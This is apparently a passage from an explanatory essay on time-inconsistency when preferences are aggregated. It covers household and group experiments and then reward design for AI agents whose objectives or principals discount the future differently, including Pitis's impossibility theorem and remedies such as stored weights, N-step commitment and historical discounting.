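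Letting the partners have different discount factors raises the pass rate to 97.2 per cent, or 2,025 couples. The required differences are mostly small. For about three-quarters of these couples, the quarterly factors need to differ by no more than 0.02, or up to 8 percentage points over a year. Older couples tend to need smaller differences. Models that explain the purchases by changes in bargaining power alone can reach a similar pass rate, but only when they are so permissive that almost any purchases would pass.

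The table somewhat overstates the success of the model with two factors. The survey records what a couple bought but not who consumed it, so the test can divide most goods between the partners in whatever way helps them to pass. The random purchases also faced a stricter test. A real couple could pass with any gap between their factors up to 0.1, but Adams and colleagues allowed the random purchases compared with that couple a gap no larger than the couple had needed, which might be only 0.02. Under the same limit as the couples, more than 40.6 per cent of the random purchases would pass.

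### Are the couples inconsistent?

Adams and colleagues conclude that most couples are time-inconsistent because the partners differ in patience. Millner and Heal object that the test is too strict, because it counts a couple as consistent only if they behave as if both partners have the same discount factor and their relative influence never changes. These conditions guarantee stationarity and time invariance, but a couple can keep to a plan without either property.

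The model that nearly all the couples pass describes such a plan, with weights fixed at the start, as they were for the twins' planner who left both accounts alone. Millner and Heal therefore read the 97.2 per cent as evidence that couples are time-consistent and respect both partners' preferences.

Their interpretation fits the definitions better, but the data can't show that the couples made such plans and kept to them. The survey records one series of purchases per couple, not what the partners had intended to buy. A year may also be too short for the impatient partner to demand a new arrangement.

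### Where the evidence meets the theorems

The token experiment is consistent with the proposition that adding up utilities creates present bias. The Spanish data also fit the theory, which predicts that couples whose members differ in patience will not behave like one person with a constant discount factor. Jackson and Yariv also mention additional sessions in which participants voted on streams and the voting cycles closely matched the theory's predictions, but their paper gives no figures.

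The results from the Rennes groups conflict with a common reading of the theorems, that a group with mixed preferences will be inconsistent in practice. They do not contradict the theorems, because the members converged on one degree of patience. Among the health workers, pairs were less consistent than individuals, which fits the common reading better, but a week is too short for the theorems' mechanism to explain the difference.

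None of these results tests the central conflict in the impossibility theorem, which is between using a constant discount factor and choosing a plan that everyone wants. The token pairs, the votes in Rennes and the choices about household visits each involved only two dates, and the conflict does not arise with two dates and shared tastes. An experimenter could test it by offering a group a three-period plan like the one Constantine and Patience both wanted, and seeing whether the group accepted it or kept to an intermediate constant discount factor.

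## An artificial agent that must balance work and play

The designers of an artificial agent choose how it ranks plans, so they can decide which of the planner's conditions to give up. An agent may serve several people, called its principals, or pursue several objectives for one person, and these can require different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that the usual way of specifying an agent's goals cannot combine such objectives consistently.

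In the usual model, the agent is in some state at each step. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, possibly at random. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The reward is a number that serves as instantaneous utility, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the present state and action. Earlier events and the time since the agent started then affect the reward only if the state records them.

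### Why the agent never starts work

In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day, because the agent wants to play now much more than later. A day of work pays only 0.3, but its discount factor is 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
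| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work for ever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The third plan is the best possible plan. On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work is worth 0.3. Seen from the first day, work is worth more than play on every later day. On the second day, for example, work is worth 0.27 and play is worth 0.25.

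Suppose the agent makes a new plan each morning with the same equal weights. On the second day it faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work until the third. It does this every day and ends up following the worst of the four plans. Foresight doesn't help. Today's choice has no effect on what the agent can do or will want tomorrow, so even an agent that expects to play forever does best by playing today.

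If a designer tries to avoid the problem by adding the two rewards and applying a single discount factor, the agent plays for ever, whatever the factor, because the reward for play (0.5) is larger than the reward for work (0.3). If the designer gives work more than five-thirds of the weight of play, the agent works for ever, which is worth 3.00.

If the state is the same every morning, no Markovian reward can make the third plan, one day of play followed by work for ever, the agent's unique favourite. Suppose the agent prefers this plan to working for ever. If it ranks plans the same way tomorrow and is consistent over time, it must also prefer a day of play followed by this plan to a day of play followed by work for ever. It therefore prefers two days of play before work to one, although the total is 3.18 for two days and 3.20 for one.

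### Four conditions that conflict

Pitis's theorem covers any environment of this kind. It has four conditions:

- Expected utility: the agent and each of its objectives rank lotteries over policies by expected utility.
- Dynamic consistency: once today's action is fixed, the agent ranks ways of continuing as it will rank them at the next step.
- Pareto indifference: if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
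- Unrestricted domain: the method of combining objectives works whatever their rewards and discount factors are.

If the discount factors can differ, these conditions cannot all hold for an agent that has a Markovian reward and gives weight to every objective.

The proof combines two formulas for the agent's value, the first of which is recursive. Dynamic consistency means that the agent ranks lotteries over continuations the same way today and tomorrow. Two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way differ only by a scale factor and an additive constant. The value of a plan today must therefore be R + γV, where R is a reward for today's action, γ is the agent's discount factor and V is the value of the continuation tomorrow.

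The second formula comes from Harsanyi's theorem, by which the agent's value is a weighted sum of the values of its objectives. In the example, let P and W be the values of a continuation to the play and work objectives, as they will stand tomorrow, and let p and w be their weights. Apart from a constant, V is pP + wW, so the recursive formula gives the continuation a value today of

γpP + γwW.

But today the play objective multiplies its continuation by 0.5 and the work objective multiplies its own by 0.9, so the weighted sum gives

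0.5pP + 0.9wW.

These can differ only by an amount that is the same for all continuations. Playing forever gives P = 1 and W = 0, working forever gives P = 0 and W = 3, and playing for one day and then working forever gives P = 0.5 and W = 2.7. These three points do not lie on a line, so the coefficients of P and W must match exactly. This requires γ = 0.5 if play has any weight and γ = 0.9 if work has any weight.

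An agent that ignored play would satisfy all four conditions, because Pareto indifference allows dictatorship. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the proof assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The argument resembles Feng and Ke's short proof for consumption streams, but Pitis's agent acts in an environment that its own choices change, and an objective's discount factor may depend on the state and the action. Letting the agent's own discount factor vary in the same way does not avoid the impossibility, because the proof applies to each state and action separately. The theorem does not need stationarity as a separate condition, because an agent with a Markovian reward already ranks the future in the same way whenever it returns to a state, much as history-independence restricts the planner in Zuber's theorem. The Markovian assumption is the easiest one for a designer to drop, since an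 agent can be built to remember more.

### Storing a weight for each objective

Pitis's repair adds one number per objective to the state, which is the objective's current weight. After each step, the agent multiplies this weight by the objective's discount factor and divides it by its own. Its reward is the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards. If the work-and-play agent uses a discount factor of 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play shrinks:

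| Day | Weight of play | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The agent now plays on the first day and works from the second, and it has no reason to change its plan. The agent's weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the same as those of the time-consistent planner who left the twins' accounts alone. The share of play falls from 50 per cent to 36 and then 24.

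The new reward is non-Markovian in the original state, because the same action yields different rewards on different days. It is Markovian in the extended state, so standard methods for finding good policies still apply. A clock could replace the stored weights if the discount factors are constant, but not if they depend on states and actions, because the weights then depend on what the agent has done.

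The agent's own discount factor remains arbitrary. With a factor of 0.7, the second day's rewards would be 0.36 for play and 0.39 for work, which discount to 0.25 and 0.27, the same values as before. How patient the agent is therefore depends only on its weights. The designer also chooses the starting weights.

### A hotel with two owners

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies how hard it is to find the best plan for an agent with several principals. In its example, two people own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year of the expansion, each owner pays $1 million and earns nothing, and from then on each earns $6 million a year. The owners' discount factors are 2/3 and 1/3. The table gives the discounted totals in millions of dollars.

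| Years before expanding | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The patient owner wants to expand at once, and the impatient one never wants to. The sum is highest if they wait two years. An agent that reset its weights every year would always want to wait two more years, so it would never expand.

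An agent without a memory or a clock can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it expands each year with a probability of one quarter, the expected sum is about 13.7. This is only 3 per cent below 14.1, so the theorem does not show that leaving out the clock always makes the sum much smaller.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent never needs to remember more than the step count to follow the best plan. After a finite number of steps, it can follow the most patient principal permanently, using the others in order of patience to break ties. Two earlier papers in operations research found similar patterns. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* gives cases in which no policy that ignores the step count comes close to the best total. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, even under constraints, some optimal policy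 stops depending on the step count after a certain point.

Bahmani and colleagues find that a computer can calculate the best plan efficiently if the discount factors are not too close together. Leaving out the counter does not make the problem easier, because deciding whether a policy without memory can reach a given total is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known that works in every case. Very similar discount factors also make planning harder, because the less patient principal keeps some influence for a long time. In one example, with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the agent may have to look 762 steps ahead before it can safely follow the more patient principal.

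Some experimental evidence also suggests that a clock helps agents that learn by trial and error. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) compares an agent whose policy depends on the date with an earlier method that used hyperbolic discounting but had the agent follow the same policy at every date. The agent with the date-dependent policy earns higher returns, including on Atari video games. Each agent has a single objective, so the experiments do not test how to combine several. But when objectives share the same rewards, a weighted sum of them is a single objective with a non-exponential discount function, so the same remedy applies.

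In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) returns to another question from the 2023 paper: why an agent should choose at random, giving better actions higher probability, rather than always choosing the best one. The paper relaxes expected utility for the agent's own random choices, so that the agent can value having options. The impossibility remains because expected utility still applies to chance events in the environment, which is all the proof requires.

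### New principals every day

The changing weights treat the first day as special. After a week, play has only 1.6 per cent of the weight. This is hard to justify if new principals take over every day, like the later generations in Millner and Heal's oil example, and one of them always wants to play. But an agent that started afresh every day would never do any work.

Pitis suggests two compromises. The first is N-step commitment, in which the agent keeps to a plan for N steps, then resets the weights and plans again. With N = 7, the work-and-play agent plays one day a week and works on the other six. The next table shows how well different values of N do by the first day's standards.

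| Days between resets | What the agent does | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plays every day | 1.00 |
| 2 | Plays every other day | 2.09 |
| 7 | Plays one day a week | 2.93 |
| 30 | Plays one day in thirty | 3.19 |
| No resets | Plays on the first day only | 3.20 |

A weekly reset gives later players a regular turn, and the first day's principals lose less than a tenth of the best total. But the agent breaks its plan at every reset, and each reset favors the principals who happen to be present that day over those who arrive a day later and have to wait.

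Historical discounting spreads the influence more evenly. The agent considers what all earlier planners wanted, but gives less weight to those from further back. For example, suppose each day has a planner who starts with a weight of 1 on both work and play. To find today's weights, the agent takes the weights that each planner so far would give today, multiplies them by h for each day since that planner made their plan, and adds up the results. If h is 0.8, yesterday's planner contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to play and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to work. Today's planner contributes 1 to each, so the weights on the second day are 1.4 for play and 1.72 for work.

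This agent plays until work has at least five-thirds of the weight of play. With h = 0.8, it plays for four days and works from the fifth. The first day's plan included only one day of play, so the agent still departs from early plans, but it eventually settles on one and keeps it. If h is below two-thirds, the old plans fade too quickly and the agent plays forever.

The weight of play settles at about 32 per cent instead of falling to zero. In this example the later players gain nothing from this, because the agent must spend each day entirely on one activity. If the agent could divide the day and the utility of time were logarithmic, equal starting weights would permanently leave play with 32 per cent of the time. The starting date also matters less over time, which partly answers the objection that a time-consistent planner's decisions depend on that date.

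Neither compromise satisfies dynamic consistency, and someone has to choose N or h. The example suggests small changes in h can greatly change the agent's behavior, since an agent with h = 0.65 never works and one with h = 0.7 eventually works every day.

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, use a fading memory for a related purpose. Their agent shares out resources and keeps a running total of what each person has received, whereas historical discounting concerns what earlier planners wanted. If the agent remembers everything, the totals and the number of states it has to learn about grow without limit. If it multiplies each total by 0.9 at every step and nobody can receive more than 1 unit per step, no total exceeds 10.

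The fading memory also affects how long a newcomer gets priority. Suppose one person uses a service alone for ten steps before a second joins. An agent that remembers everything and tries to equalise the totals gives the newcomer priority until the newcomer has caught up. With a fading memory, that priority ends sooner. Kumar and Yeoh think full compensation could be unfair to the first person, who took nothing from anyone while alone. But if the second person had been waiting all along while the agent ignored them, the fading memory would let the agent forget a real injustice.
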